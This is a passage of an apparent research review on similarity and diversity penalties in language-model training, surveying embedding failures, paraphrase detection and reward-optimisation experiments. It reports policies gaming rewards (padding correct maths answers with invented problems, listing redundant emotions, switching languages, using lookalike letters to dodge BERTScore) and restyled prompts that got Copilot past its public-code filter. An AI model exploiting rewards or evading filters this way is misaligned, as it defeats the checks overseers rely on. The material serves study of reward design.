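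Much of that difference comes from the overlap itself. Frias therefore built 80 pairs in which same-meaning and opposite-meaning versions shared the same number of words with the original. He measured how often a randomly chosen same-meaning pair scored higher than an opposite-meaning one; guessing would give 50%. With word overlap at about 0.72, the two best models reached 79% to 90%. Across the whole set, a configuration from a working product scored close to 50%. The better models therefore do detect meaning, but a large change in wording can outweigh it.

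A paraphrase can lower the similarity score and still be caught by a penalty. The product Frias examined compares rewritten instructions with the originals and flags those with a cosine similarity below 0.60. He gave it 15 faithful rewrites, some of which shared hardly any words with the original, and all of them scored between 0.87 and 0.99. A similarity penalty with a threshold of 0.60 would have caught them all. A penalty set at 0.95, the default threshold of one popular filter for duplicate documents, would have missed at least the lowest-scoring rewrite.

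No single threshold suited both pairs with similar wording and pairs with different wording. The best thresholds for the two groups differed by 0.11 to 0.56, depending on the model and task. A designer who tunes τ on near copies will probably set it too high to catch thorough rewrites.

The kind of text may also matter. When Wang and colleagues prompted a language model to paraphrase AI-written passages, the average BERTScore was 0.88 on one mixed collection, 0.85 on another and 0.82 on peer reviews of research papers, which were longer and more specialised.

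Frias's test set is a small collection of short software and clinical instructions, labelled by one person. The embedding models in his study and Tacheny's all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may make fewer errors.

### Catching paraphrases by searching stored outputs

The best-known evidence that similarity can be used to recognise paraphrases comes from research on detecting AI-written text. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) first built DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter paraphraser trained on 6.3 million pairs of passages from different English translations of the same novels. Users can set how many words it changes and how much it reorders the content. At its strongest setting, it cut the detection rate of DetectGPT, which relies on how probable a text is under a language model, from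 70.3% to 4.6% at 1% false positives. It also cut the detection rate for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, from 100% to 57.2%.

Both detectors look for traces of how a text was produced. Krishna and colleagues proposed comparing its content instead:

1. The company that runs the language model stores every output.
2. Someone submits a text, and the system finds the stored output most similar to it.
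3. If that similarity exceeds a threshold, the system reports the text as AI-written.

They tried two ways of measuring similarity. P-SP is an embedding model trained on paraphrases. It gave an average of 0.76 to different translations of the same paragraph and only 0.09 to random paragraphs from the same book. The alternative was BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, followed by a count of the words the two texts had in common. These are the detection rates for DIPPER's strongest paraphrases of answers by GPT2-XL, an early language model:

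| Stored texts | P-SP (embeddings) | BM25 (shared words) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 answers by the same model | 87.7% | 97.8% |
| 9,000 answers by three models to the same questions | 75.4% | 95.2% |
| 3,000 answers by the same model and 43,000 chatbot replies | 84.8% | 97.5% |

The best of the other detectors caught 55.8%. With 15 million stored outputs, the search still caught 97.3% of paraphrased book passages and 80.4% of paraphrased Wikipedia passages.

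BM25, which scores word overlap, beat the embedding model in every comparison, so the study is weaker evidence for embedding penalties than its headline suggests. A 300-token passage contains many names and unusual terms that BM25 can match, and DIPPER was not designed to remove them. Shorter texts contain fewer such terms, and BM25 detected fewer than 25% of paraphrases cut to 20 tokens. The embedding model did worst when the store held several answers to each question, probably because human-written answers to those questions then had closer matches in the store, which would have required a higher threshold. Penalising similarity to a single text b is easier, because there are fewer chance matches and the designer can set a lower threshold.

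Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) replied in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* by running DIPPER repeatedly on its own output. They stored 1,000 passages written by a language model and paraphrased each one up to five times. The search still detected almost all of them after one round, but fewer than about 60% after five.

Whether this counts as successful paraphrasing depends on how much of the content survived. Krishna and colleagues warned that repeated paraphrasing would cause "excessive semantic drift". *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that a match can fail either because the text has lost its meaning or because the matcher has missed a true paraphrase.

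Sadasivan and colleagues asked people to rate paraphrases of 20 passages. After one round of paraphrasing, 70% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, meaning that at most minor details had changed. After five rounds, this fell to 61%, and raters judged that most of the information was gone in 18% of cases, up from none. In one of the paper's examples, surgeons remove a patient's appendix in the original and "a large primary cancer and five smaller growths" in the paraphrase. However, accuracy on a question-answering test fell only from 97% to 95.5%.

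About 40% of passages escaped after five rounds, and about 39% of the ratings were 3 or lower. Most of the escaped passages could be ones whose content had changed. These figures can't show whether that is the case, because the study didn't rate the escaped passages separately and the rated passages came from a larger language model.

Sadasivan and colleagues also constructed false matches. If someone asks the language model to paraphrase a student's essay, the paraphrase enters the store, and the search then reports the student's original as AI-written. This worked every time. The similarity score is correct, since the two texts mean the same thing, but it doesn't show which was written first.

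### Small edits that change the meaning

It is much easier to make an embedding model miss a change of meaning. Frias tested the product described above on 56 edits that broke the meaning of an instruction, and it flagged none of them. "Withhold the study drug" and "Administer the study drug", in otherwise identical sentences, scored 0.96. The scores were misleading for negation but most misleading when "must" became "should" or a quantity changed, because these edits nearly always scored higher than faithful rewrites.

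*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from SONAR, another sentence-embedding model. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants gave the two versions a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raised it to 0.98. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) made this comparison more systematically by inserting either harmless words or negations into sentences, and found that only some models could tell the two apart.

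Further training can help. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tuned embedding models on examples of negation and hedging written by a language model, to make them more sensitive to both. But *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports that training a model to separate near-identical sentences with different meanings made it worse at general search.

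Together with the results on heavy rewording, these errors show that a policy can lower its output's similarity to b much more by replacing most of the words than by negating b or changing a number in it, which has little effect. The errors themselves don't help a policy avoid a similarity penalty.

### Sentence-level and token-level scores

BERTScore compares texts token by token, so it might respond better to small edits than a single embedding for the whole sentence. Wang and colleagues checked this before choosing BERTScore as the constraint for their trained paraphraser. They took 143 sentences, produced a faithful paraphrase of each, and then made one rule-based change to the paraphrase that altered its meaning. They recorded how far each score fell, as a percentage of the faithful paraphrase's score:

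| Change | Pairs | Sentence-T5 (whole sentence) | BERTScore (token by token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context, such as time or condition | 26 | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| Logical constraint | 51 | 5.9% | 11.7% |
| Logical relation | 51 | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Swapped roles | 15 | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| All | 143 | 3.9% | 8.9% |

Sentence-T5 gave "Alicia gave Marcus the camera" and "Marcus gave Alicia the camera" a similarity of 0.997, while BERTScore gave them 0.917. Wang and colleagues caution that the two scores use different scales and that the test does not show BERTScore to be better in general. BERTScore's larger drop may also be too small to rule out such edits, because their constraint required an average BERTScore of at least 0.85, and all five role swaps and similar edits printed in the paper score above 0.91.

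BERTScore also has weaknesses. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (Kassem and Saad, 2024) reports that it gives a high score to the pair "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop". *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that cosines between the token embeddings of BERT, an early language model, understate the similarity of common words.

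BERTScore can also be far too low for texts that have the same meaning. One attack in the tests by Wang and colleagues replaces letters with lookalike characters from other alphabets. A language model judge gave the resulting texts an average of 4.62 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but their BERTScore was 0.34. A policy that learned this trick could repeat b almost exactly and avoid a BERTScore penalty.

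Kassem and Saad used an entailment check instead, averaging the probability that the first text implies the second and the probability that the second implies the first. This is stricter, but the average can still be about 0.5, their cut-off for keeping an example, when only one direction holds. Entailment models can also fail on unfamiliar text. Frias tried one in place of cosine similarity, and it ranked a faithful rewrite above an edit that changed the meaning 83% of the time on the first set of examples, but only 53% of the time on a set written separately.

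### Why average error does not bound what a policy can find

All these tests use texts chosen without regard to their similarity score, whereas training favours texts that score low. Suppose an embedding model misses 5% of the faithful rewordings of b. If the policy samples eight independent rewordings, the chance that the model misses at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, and with 64 samples it rises to about 96%. Real samples resemble one another, so finding a missed paraphrase would usually take more samples.

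Selecting among paraphrases can lower detection even without training. When Sadasivan and colleagues kept whichever of the five paraphrasing rounds scored lowest for each passage, the detection rate fell to about 50%. The same search had detected almost every passage after a single round.

An average error rate also hides how the errors are spread across texts. A 5% rate could mean that the model misses one in twenty rewordings of every text, in which case a policy could eventually evade the penalty for any b. It could also mean that the model misses every rewording of one text in twenty and no rewordings of the other texts. Most penalties would then hold, at least against the kinds of rewording in the test. They could still fail against other kinds. A test made up of ordinary paraphrases would not include lookalike letters, for example, and a policy that found that trick could use it in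 every output.

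## Training models to be unlike, or like, a given text

Language models trained to be unlike a given text soon stop copying it, but the experiments so far don't show that they keep its meaning. The most direct experiment is Kassem's work on memorised text, where the printed examples mix altered facts, partial rewording and broken text. Experiments that reward similarity give clearer evidence that training can find the weak points of a learned similarity score.

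### Kassem's experiments

Kassem used GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, all trained on a large public dataset called the Pile. Kassem took 15,000 passages that researchers had picked because models reproduce them easily, and set aside 1,500 of them for testing. The reward was based on a comparison between the policy's continuation of each 50-token prompt and the next 50 tokens of the original. Kassem trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), from which GRPO was developed, and used a KL penalty of β = 0.2.

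Kassem compared three rewards: 100 minus the SacreBLEU score, the same reward with a deduction for high perplexity, and negative BERTScore. Negative BERTScore gave the best balance between dissimilarity and fluency, and the main results come from models trained with it. Dissimilarity in the table is 100 minus SacreBLEU, so it measures only differences in wording.

| Model | Dissimilarity, before and after | Perplexity, before and after | Outputs above 75% overlap, before and after |
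|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 59.6 → 67.7 | 3.9 → 4.0 | – |
| 1.3 billion | 34.2 → 53.2 | 2.2 → 2.6 | 910 → 497 |
| 2.7 billion | 27.2 → 61.8 | 1.9 → 4.5 | 1,036 → 321 |

The largest model changed most and needed the fewest passes through the data. It had also memorised the most text to begin with. The effect carried over to a harder test, which added another 100 tokens of the passage before the prompt, making recitation easier. In that test, the largest model's dissimilarity rose from 10.6 to 44.6.

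The outputs went from changed capitals to reworded phrases and, when training ran too long, to nonsense. Changing the capitals did little to raise the reward. Kassem observed this order but gives no count of the outputs at each stage.

The late collapse into nonsense is what theory predicts for this kind of reward. The reward had no threshold, so every further drop in similarity increased it, and it had no term for helpfulness or correctness. Only the KL penalty kept the policy close to sensible text. In the worked example earlier, paraphrasing earned more reward than changing the content because changing the content hurt task performance. Kassem's policy had no task, so its training did much less to preserve the content.

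The three rewards are also hard to compare. By the formula for the best policy, a fall in BERTScore from 1 to 0.6 multiplies an output's odds by e², or about 7, when β is 0.2. SacreBLEU ranges from 0 to 100, and a fall of 40 points would multiply the odds by e²⁰⁰. Unless Kassem rescaled the rewards, the KL penalty did almost nothing in the SacreBLEU runs. This would help explain why the largest model ended with a perplexity of 6.1 when trained on SacreBLEU and 4.5 when trained on BERTScore for the same number of epochs. The deduction for perplexity didn't reliably help either. It lowered the perplexity of the 1.3-billion-parameter model's outputs from 3.7 to 2.9 but raised that of the 2.7-billion-parameter model's from 6.1 to 8.6.

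### Whether the outputs were paraphrases

Kassem wanted the policy to reword text, so rewording would not evade anything its designer wanted to stop. But it is unclear whether the policy reworded the text at all. Kassem's own example, the altered address discussed earlier, changes a fact. According to the paper, the models learned to change names and numbers, or to swap a phrase for "a similar entity", which usually changes a fact too.

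Kassem prints eight continuations from before and after training. The one closest to a paraphrase is a website's disclaimer. In the original, the website's writers say they are not acting as licensed professionals and recommend consulting a lawyer. The trained model wrote that they are not a professional body and don't claim to be, and left out the recommendation to see a lawyer. The first sentence of the trained model's version is still a verbatim copy.

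Other continuations change the content. In one, the original text of a court order explains what happens if the Supreme Court of Ohio dismisses an appeal. After training, the continuation covers the denial of a motion instead and adds a seven-day deadline. It reads like a court order and has a dissimilarity of 87.6, but it would mislead anyone who relied on it. In another, the continuation of a software licence shrinks to little more than "com" and some asterisks.

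That last example also shows a problem with using perplexity to measure fluency. The broken continuation had a perplexity of 2.1, barely above the memorised version's 1.9 and well below the trained model's average. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee fluency, because the original model can assign high probability to broken text. High perplexity doesn't necessarily mean the text is broken, either. Memorised text has an unusually low perplexity, so almost any change raises it, even if the new text is fluent.

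The count of outputs above 75% overlap has similar limits. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) chose that threshold by inspecting examples and warned that it could overcount or undercount copies. The disclaimer scores about 47 after training, so it counts as a success despite its copied opening. A continuation below the threshold could also contain someone's telephone number.

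The experiment falls short of the four-part test set out at the start in several ways. The models in the table were trained against BERTScore, but Kassem evaluated them with SacreBLEU and perplexity, so it is unknown how far BERTScore fell. Replacing words with synonyms lowers SacreBLEU sharply and BERTScore much less, so comparing the two falls would have given a rough idea of how much was rewording and how much was new content. The experiment also had no independent measure of whether the meaning survived or how often the policy still conveyed a memorised fact, and the only comparison was with the untrained model.

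The models are also old and small, and they continue text rather than follow instructions. A present-day model would probably start out much more likely to produce faithful rewordings. If so, Kassem's results may understate how readily a current model would paraphrase and may overstate how readily it would write nonsense.

### Near copies that pass verbatim filters

A model can also get past a similarity check without any training against it. Ippolito and colleagues built a filter called MemFree. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a run of 10 tokens that appears at least 10 times in the Pile. If it would, the filter sets the token's probability to zero and the model chooses from the rest. The lookup can wrongly flag a run but never misses one, so no run that meets this threshold can get through.

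They tested the filter on GPT-Neo-family models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, again asking for 50 tokens of continuation. Similarity to the original fell most for passages the models had memorised well, but the average BLEU score, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed near 0.6 at every model size. In the failures, the models changed as little as one token in ten and then returned to the memorised text. They misspelled a word, altered punctuation or spacing, or wrote "&" for "and". For 0.16% of passages, the filter made the output noticeably more similar to the original.

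A hard cut-off should behave this way, because setting the probability of blocked tokens to zero leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. The model therefore moves to the tokens that were already next most probable, and after the opening of a memorised passage, these often produce a near copy. Kassem's policy also started with changes of letter case, before training led it to make larger changes.

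The same thing happened with GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, which had an option to block suggestions that overlapped with public code by about 150 characters. Given the opening of a famous function from the video game *Quake*, Copilot stopped before completing it. When Ippolito and colleagues put a comment mark before each line of the prompt, or gave the variables French names, Copilot wrote out the whole function in the new style. Even without such changes to the prompt, Copilot sometimes changed some capitals or spacing, or made small errors, when reproducing widely duplicated text, and the near copy passed the filter.

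Two larger language models, GPT-3 and PaLM, also continued well-known licences, speeches and song lyrics when the prompt had doubled spaces or was entirely in lower case. Prompts in capitals worked least often. These tests had no filter, but a filter that looked only for exact matches would have missed the restyled continuations.

Unlike Kassem's examples, these outputs clearly keep the original content, since a function with French variable names still computes the same thing. But the filters compared characters or tokens, and an embedding model would probably score most of these outputs as near duplicates. The results are therefore good evidence that a model can easily get around a penalty on exact wording, but only weak evidence about penalties on meaning. They also support one assumption behind the theory, that the starting model already gives some restyled versions of a text a fair probability.

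### Later work on copyright, unlearning and privacy

In research on copyright, paraphrase is often the goal. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Obliviate*, select tokens within memorised passages and change the probabilities a model gives them, so that the model no longer reproduces the passages exactly but still understands their content. In both this method and ParaPO, which trained models to prefer paraphrases, a reworded passage counts as a success. Neither study tests what happens when a designer wants to remove the content itself.

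Unlearning experiments are meant to remove the content, but recent ones mostly use other rewards. Balbastre and colleagues aim to reduce indirect leakage as well as direct mentions, and want the model to give a useful, more general answer where it can. In the run described earlier, however, the reward checked only for listed terms, and the larger model continued to reveal facts about people more often than it named them.

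*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) uses a language model as the judge. The aim is to make a model forget a known algorithm, then test whether it can work the algorithm out again with hints. During the forgetting stage, the judge checks whether each response discloses the algorithm and whether it is readable, and the reward favours readable responses that do not disclose it. The judge should mark a paraphrase of the algorithm as disclosure and a row of question marks as unreadable. The policy could still exploit the judge's mistakes, but hiding the algorithm from a reader is harder than lowering cosine similarity.

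The closest recent match to an embedding-similarity penalty comes from recommender systems. These systems often turn descriptions of films or books into embeddings, from which an attacker can partly reconstruct the text. In *PGPO*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) use GRPO to train a language model to replace each descriptive term with another. One part of the reward is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the old and new terms, a linear penalty with no threshold.

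Two further components of the reward constrain the policy. One favours replacements that preserve the pattern of similarities among neighbouring terms, so that films that were alike stay alike. The other keeps each new term about as far from the centre of its category as the term it replaces, because Lin and colleagues expected degenerate outputs without it. The trained model's replacements made the attack much less successful. On the film data, the F1 score for recovering sensitive category labels, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.27 with the original descriptions to 0.07 with the replacements.

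The policy did not learn to paraphrase around the penalty, because every prompt included an instruction not to use synonyms or rephrasings of the original term. A change in meaning was therefore the intended result, and the experiment can't show what the similarity reward would have produced by itself.

Lin and colleagues' results do show that cosine similarity reveals little about how a text was changed. They adjusted four other methods so that the replacement texts had about the same average similarity to the originals, between 0.62 and 0.64 on the film data. The outputs of one method, InferDPT, were extremely improbable under a language model, with an average negative log-likelihood of 61.8, compared with 5.7 for the trained model and 2.0 for the original descriptions. Noisy text and readable text with a different meaning had practically the same similarity score, and a faithful paraphrase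 could have had that score too.

None of these experiments meets the four-part test, and no other published experiment is known to meet it. The closest one that uses embeddings forbids paraphrase, and the closest one that shows persistent content, by Balbastre and colleagues, penalises listed words. Nobody seems to have combined an embedding penalty with an independent check of meaning, a count of how often the content persists, and a matching run without the penalty.

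### Rewards for similarity to a reference

Experiments that reward similarity to a given text can show whether training can find the flaws in a score meant to capture meaning, but they don't test whether the score misses paraphrases.

BLEURT is a language model trained to predict how people would rate a translation, given a reference translation to compare it with. In an early example from machine translation, *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) used minimum risk training, which makes sampled translations more probable the better they score. The training uncovered stock sentences that BLEURT scored well as translations of almost anything. The equivalent for a similarity penalty would be a style of writing that gets a low similarity score against every text, whatever the writing conveys. Text written with the lookalike letters that defeat BERTScore comes close to this.

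A gap between two scores does not by itself prove exploitation, though. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) also trained on BLEURT, and its translations had lower BLEU scores on all three main datasets. The researchers examined the translations where the two scores disagreed most, with BLEURT up by at least 0.3 and BLEU down by at least 3%. Most of these had improved, for example through better word order or by leaving less out, and their BLEU scores had fallen because they used different words from the reference. The researchers also found cases where rare words led BLEURT to give very different scores to translations of nearly equal quality, so BLEURT did have flaws that training could exploit.

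In two recent emotion-recognition systems, the policy exploited synonyms. In *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model lists the emotions shown in a video. The reward compares the list with human labels, using diagrams of related emotions to group words that mean the same. Adding a synonym therefore doesn't lower the reward, and each further guess might match another label. Both systems began producing long lists of redundant emotion words. In AffectGPT-R1, the researchers had also removed the KL penalty because it held back performance, so the objective did little to discourage these lists.

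To stop the long lists, Lian and colleagues multiplied the reward in AffectGPT-RL by a factor that shrinks as the list grows longer than the correct one. They tried three versions, which multiply the reward by 0.25, 0.50 and 0.61 when there are three correct labels and the model gives six. All three worked. The recognition score was 68.39 without a length penalty and between 67.60 and 68.05 with one, so an advantage of less than one point had been enough to make the policy visibly pad its lists.

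The scorer made neither of the two errors described earlier. It recognised synonyms correctly, but the reward counted them in a flawed way. If an embedding model never missed a paraphrase, a language model could not avoid the penalty by rewording, but it could still exploit a badly designed reward that used the embedding model.

Length can also inflate scores based on exact wording. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) rewards simplified sentences with SARI, which checks whether a model adds, keeps and deletes the same word sequences as a human editor did. In early trials, one model often failed to stop writing. The extra text could lower the deletion part of the score, but it also gave the model more chances to match sequences in the human version. The researchers added a length penalty before the model could learn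 to exploit this, as well as a deduction for copying the original sentence unchanged. Because they foresaw this loophole rather than seeing a model learn to use it, it is weaker evidence than the emotion lists.

Zhang and colleagues, whose work on Tibetan rewards similarity only above a threshold, describe outputs that mix Tibetan and Chinese as another case of reward hacking. Their comparison of rewards for translation makes that doubtful:

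| Reward | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity and language check | 0.72 |
| BLEU and language check | 0.64 |
| BLEU, embedding similarity and language check | 0.62 |
| BLEU and embedding similarity, no language check | 0.23 |

The similarity was 0.56 before reinforcement learning. If the policy had learned to exploit the embedding model by mixing languages, similarity should have risen, but in the run without the language check it fell far below 0.56. The check was clearly useful, but the problem it solved looks more like failed training than a successful exploit. The table also has no run with embedding similarity as the only reward, which would have tested this directly.

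With the check in place, the policy shows little sign of over-optimising the score. BLEU, which was not part of that reward, rose from 0.40 to 0.45 along with similarity. Ordinary fine-tuning on the full set of human translations reached a similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.72 for the policy trained to maximise it. Reinforcement learning ran for only one pass through the data at a low learning rate, so training may have ended long before the policy reached outputs whose similarity the embedding model overestimates.

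## Training models to be unlike their own earlier outputs

Penalties meant to discourage repetition compare an output with other text by the same policy. Designers usually call them diversity or novelty rewards, because subtracting similarity rewards distance. Some versions compare each output with everything the policy wrote earlier in training, and others compare outputs for the same prompt with one another.

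When a model is penalized for resembling its own earlier outputs, the set of texts to avoid grows during training. With a fixed text b, the policy can find one faithful paraphrase that scores below the threshold and keep using it. Here, each output is added to the set, so the policy has to keep varying what it writes. It can do this by rewording, but also by producing irrelevant text or nonsense, and the published failures include more of these than of clean paraphrase. Rewording is nearly always a failure in this setting, because the designer wants different ideas or solutions rather than the same idea reworded.

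### Averages over a long history

Hong and colleagues' novelty reward includes the negative of the average cosine similarity between a new output and all earlier ones. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, found that this average becomes less useful as the history grows, because a policy can repeat an outlier and still be rewarded.

Suppose the history holds 1,000 texts and the policy finds an unusual text whose average similarity to them is 0.10. After the policy has written that text ten times, another copy's average similarity to the history is (1,000 × 0.10 + 10 × 1) / 1,010, or about 0.11. A new text on a more typical subject might have an average similarity of 0.35, so the policy gets a higher reward for writing the outlier an eleventh time. If nothing else were added to the history, it could write the outlier about 385 times before the average reached 0.35. With 10,000 texts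 in the history, ten copies would raise the average only from 0.10 to 0.101.

By contrast, the outlier's similarity to its nearest neighbour is 1 as soon as the history contains one copy. Zhao and colleagues therefore average over only the 16 most similar earlier texts. If the outlier's other neighbours have a similarity of 0.3, one copy raises this average to 0.34 and sixteen copies raise it to 1. The reward therefore penalises a few repeats lightly and many repeats heavily. Hong and colleagues' other novelty term, which uses BLEU to compare word sequences, did not need this change. BLEU counts a sequence as matched if any earlier text contains it, so it is already much like a nearest-neighbour measure.

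The evidence that policies repeat outliers is less direct than the arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues plotted the average embedding of the outputs at each training step. The averages moved mostly in one direction under the original reward and spread more evenly under their method. That fits the explanation, but a plot of averages doesn't show how often texts were repeated, and their method differed from the original in other ways.

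They also compared versions that differed only in the number of neighbours. Averaging over the whole history gave the greatest mean distance between outputs, 0.411 against 0.391 with 16 neighbours. This is unsurprising, because that version rewards almost exactly this quantity. It did worse on the other three measures of diversity. One was the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different items a set contains. Computed from word sequences, the score was 0.90 with the whole history and 0.96 with 16 neighbours. Computed from embeddings, it was 0.117 with the whole history and 0.123 with 16 neighbours, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Using a single neighbour gave Vendi scores about as low as using the whole history.

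The nearest-neighbour version removes the reward for repeating an outlier exactly, but the policy can still get rewarded for rewording it if the embedding model doesn't recognise the paraphrase. The four measures can't show whether this happened, because each relies on either word overlap or embeddings, and both count an unrecognised paraphrase as diversity. Both methods also use a separate classifier to discourage gibberish, which would otherwise be an easy way to get the novelty reward.

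### Average distance and the determinant

When the reward compares several answers to one prompt, the average distance between pairs is also a flawed measure of diversity, because it can be high even if the answers fall into two tight clusters that are far apart. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average with a determinant, a single number calculated from the table of similarities between all the answers. The method is called diversity quality optimization (DQO).

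For two embeddings of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², the squared area of the parallelogram they span. For three embeddings, it is the squared volume of the solid they span, and the same idea extends to larger groups. If two of the three embeddings are identical, the solid is flat and the determinant is zero, no matter how different the third is.

Suppose a policy writes two groups of three answers, and distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. In the first group, two answers are identical and the third is unrelated to them. In the second, all three differ moderately, with a cosine similarity of 0.5 between each pair.

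| Group | Average distance | Determinant | Determinant after adding 1 to each diagonal entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical, one unrelated | 0.67 | 0 | 6.00 |
| Three moderately different | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.75 |

The average favours the group with the duplicate, and the determinant favours the group of three different answers. DQO adds the logarithm of the determinant, times a weight α, to the total reward of the group. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy has the same form as before, except that it now assigns probabilities to whole groups of answers:

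π*(group) ∝ π0(group)·exp(total reward/β)·(determinant)^(α/β)

Under this formula, a group with an exact duplicate would never occur. But the logarithm of a number near zero is a large negative number, and Chen and colleagues found that this made training unstable. They therefore add 1 to each diagonal entry of the similarity table before taking the determinant, which keeps the diversity term bounded. The last column of the table shows that the preference for three different answers remains but is much weaker.

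Adding 1 to the diagonal also changes how much the policy gains from rewording. With two answers, rewording one so that their cosine falls from 0.95 to 0.80 multiplies the plain determinant by 3.7. Lowering it further to 0, which would normally take a different subject, multiplies the determinant by only 2.8. The plain determinant therefore rewards turning a near copy into a paraphrase more than turning a paraphrase into something new. With the added 1, the first step raises the determinant by 8% and the second by 19%, so new content gets the larger reward.

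Chen and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a small task. They trained a policy to recommend a city to visit and give a reason, then sampled 100 answers from each trained version.

| Diversity term | Cities recommended | Most frequent cities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| Average pairwise distance | 4 | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37 |
| Determinant | 11 | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19 |

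The policy trained on pairwise distance named one of two cities in 85 of its 100 answers, much as the argument about clusters predicts. The policy trained on the determinant did better, but its count of eleven cities overstates its diversity, since seven of them appeared only once and the top three made up 86 of its 100 answers. The chance that two randomly chosen answers name different cities was 6% with no diversity term, 62% with pairwise distance and 71% with the determinant, so most of the improvement came from having any diversity term. The embeddings also covered the reasons given for each choice, so a policy could raise its reward by giving new reasons for the same city, which a count of cities would not reveal.

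### How much of the variety was wording

On broader tasks, DQO raised several measures of diversity with little loss of quality. Most of these measures count shared words, so a policy that only reworded its answers would do well on them. Ratings by the language model GPT-4o-mini suggest that some of the gain came from such rewording. On answers to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it rated the ordinary policy's diversity at 0.2 out of 1 and DQO's at 0.5. Its explanation was largely about phrasing. The ordinary policy kept opening with "To solve this problem, we'll break it down", while DQO's answers had more varied openings and named their steps differently.

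That is roughly what one would expect with arithmetic problems, because correct solutions to the same problem share much of their content. To differ from its earlier outputs, a policy has to find a different method, change the wording or add something.

Other results suggest the variety is real. The share of problems for which at least one of ten answers scored as correct rose from 87.9% to 91.2%, although the share answered correctly on a single try stayed at about 76%. Rewording a wrong answer would not make it right, so the policy must have tried different calculations at least some of the time. People also tended to find DQO's answers more diverse, with an average preference of 0.66 across 18 prompts from four tasks, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

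Pushing harder for diversity made the answers worse. When Chen and colleagues added 0.1 to the diagonal instead of 1, which makes the penalty on near duplicates much steeper, the proportion of distinct four-word sequences in answers to general instructions rose from 0.69 to 0.96, but the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44. On GSM8K, making the same change and doubling the diversity weight cut accuracy from 76.7% to 63.5%.

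### Padding after a correct answer

In the clearest exploit of DQO, the policy added unrelated text instead of paraphrasing. In early runs on GSM8K, the quality reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, and the policy learned to solve the problem before adding this text. In one example, it correctly worked out that Gretchen had 110 coins, then wrote a multiple-choice question about the units digit of a sum of powers of five and began to solve it.

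The padding worked because the embedding model turned the whole response into one list of numbers. Two solutions to the coin problem would normally have similar embeddings, but adding different padding after each one made the embeddings less similar. The policy could earn the diversity reward by varying the padding, without changing the solution that earned the quality reward.

Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this with a second similarity score. They multiplied the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the response, so that off-topic text would reduce the reward. The policy then wrote padding that was superficially on topic. Given a problem about how many hours Bobby's lunches and breaks added up to over five days, it gave the right answer, five hours, then invented and solved a problem about walking Bobby's dog. An embedding model that responds mostly to topic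 can easily rate a second word problem about Bobby as close to the first.

The padding disappeared when a reward model scored the whole response for quality. The extra text then lowered that score, even if it increased diversity. Chen and colleagues print one example of each exploit and give no rates, so it isn't clear how often either occurred. Their remedy also needs a reward model that penalizes padding, and many designers train on mathematics because they can check the answer without a reward model.

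The failed check suggests that adding a second embedding score may not fix the flaws of the first. The cosine similarity between prompt and response can filter out off-topic text, but it doesn't measure whether on-topic text contributes anything. The embedding model also correctly scored the padded responses as different from one another, so this exploit differs from one in which the model fails to recognize a paraphrase.

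### Rewards for new wording

Two other experiments measured diversity by word overlap, not embeddings, so they are only indirect evidence about embedding penalties.

The first comes from DARLING, a method by Li and colleagues that rewards answers a trained classifier judges to differ in meaning. To test whether the classifier was necessary, they replaced it with the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer to the same prompt. Both versions multiplied diversity by quality, so a wrong answer to a mathematics problem received no reward for being different. The open-ended results below are for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the mathematics results are for a Qwen model with 4 billion.

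| Diversity reward | Distinct answers to open-ended prompts | Mathematics, correct on one try | Mathematics, correct at least once in 128 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.28 | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| None | 2.08 | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Four-word sequences | 3.59 | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Learned classifier | 5.49 | 26.9% | 61.0% |

On mathematics, the policy often exploited the word-sequence reward by writing in another language or by reflecting on its own performance. One printed answer solves a geometry problem, then adds sections on the hard parts, what the policy had learned and how it would rate the question's difficulty. These sections are the same kind of padding as in DQO. Switching language is closer to paraphrase, since a translated solution keeps all the content and shares almost no word sequences with the original. Li and colleagues don't count how much of the foreign text restated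 the solution and how much was filler. They used no KL penalty on mathematics, so nothing in the objective kept the policy in its usual language.

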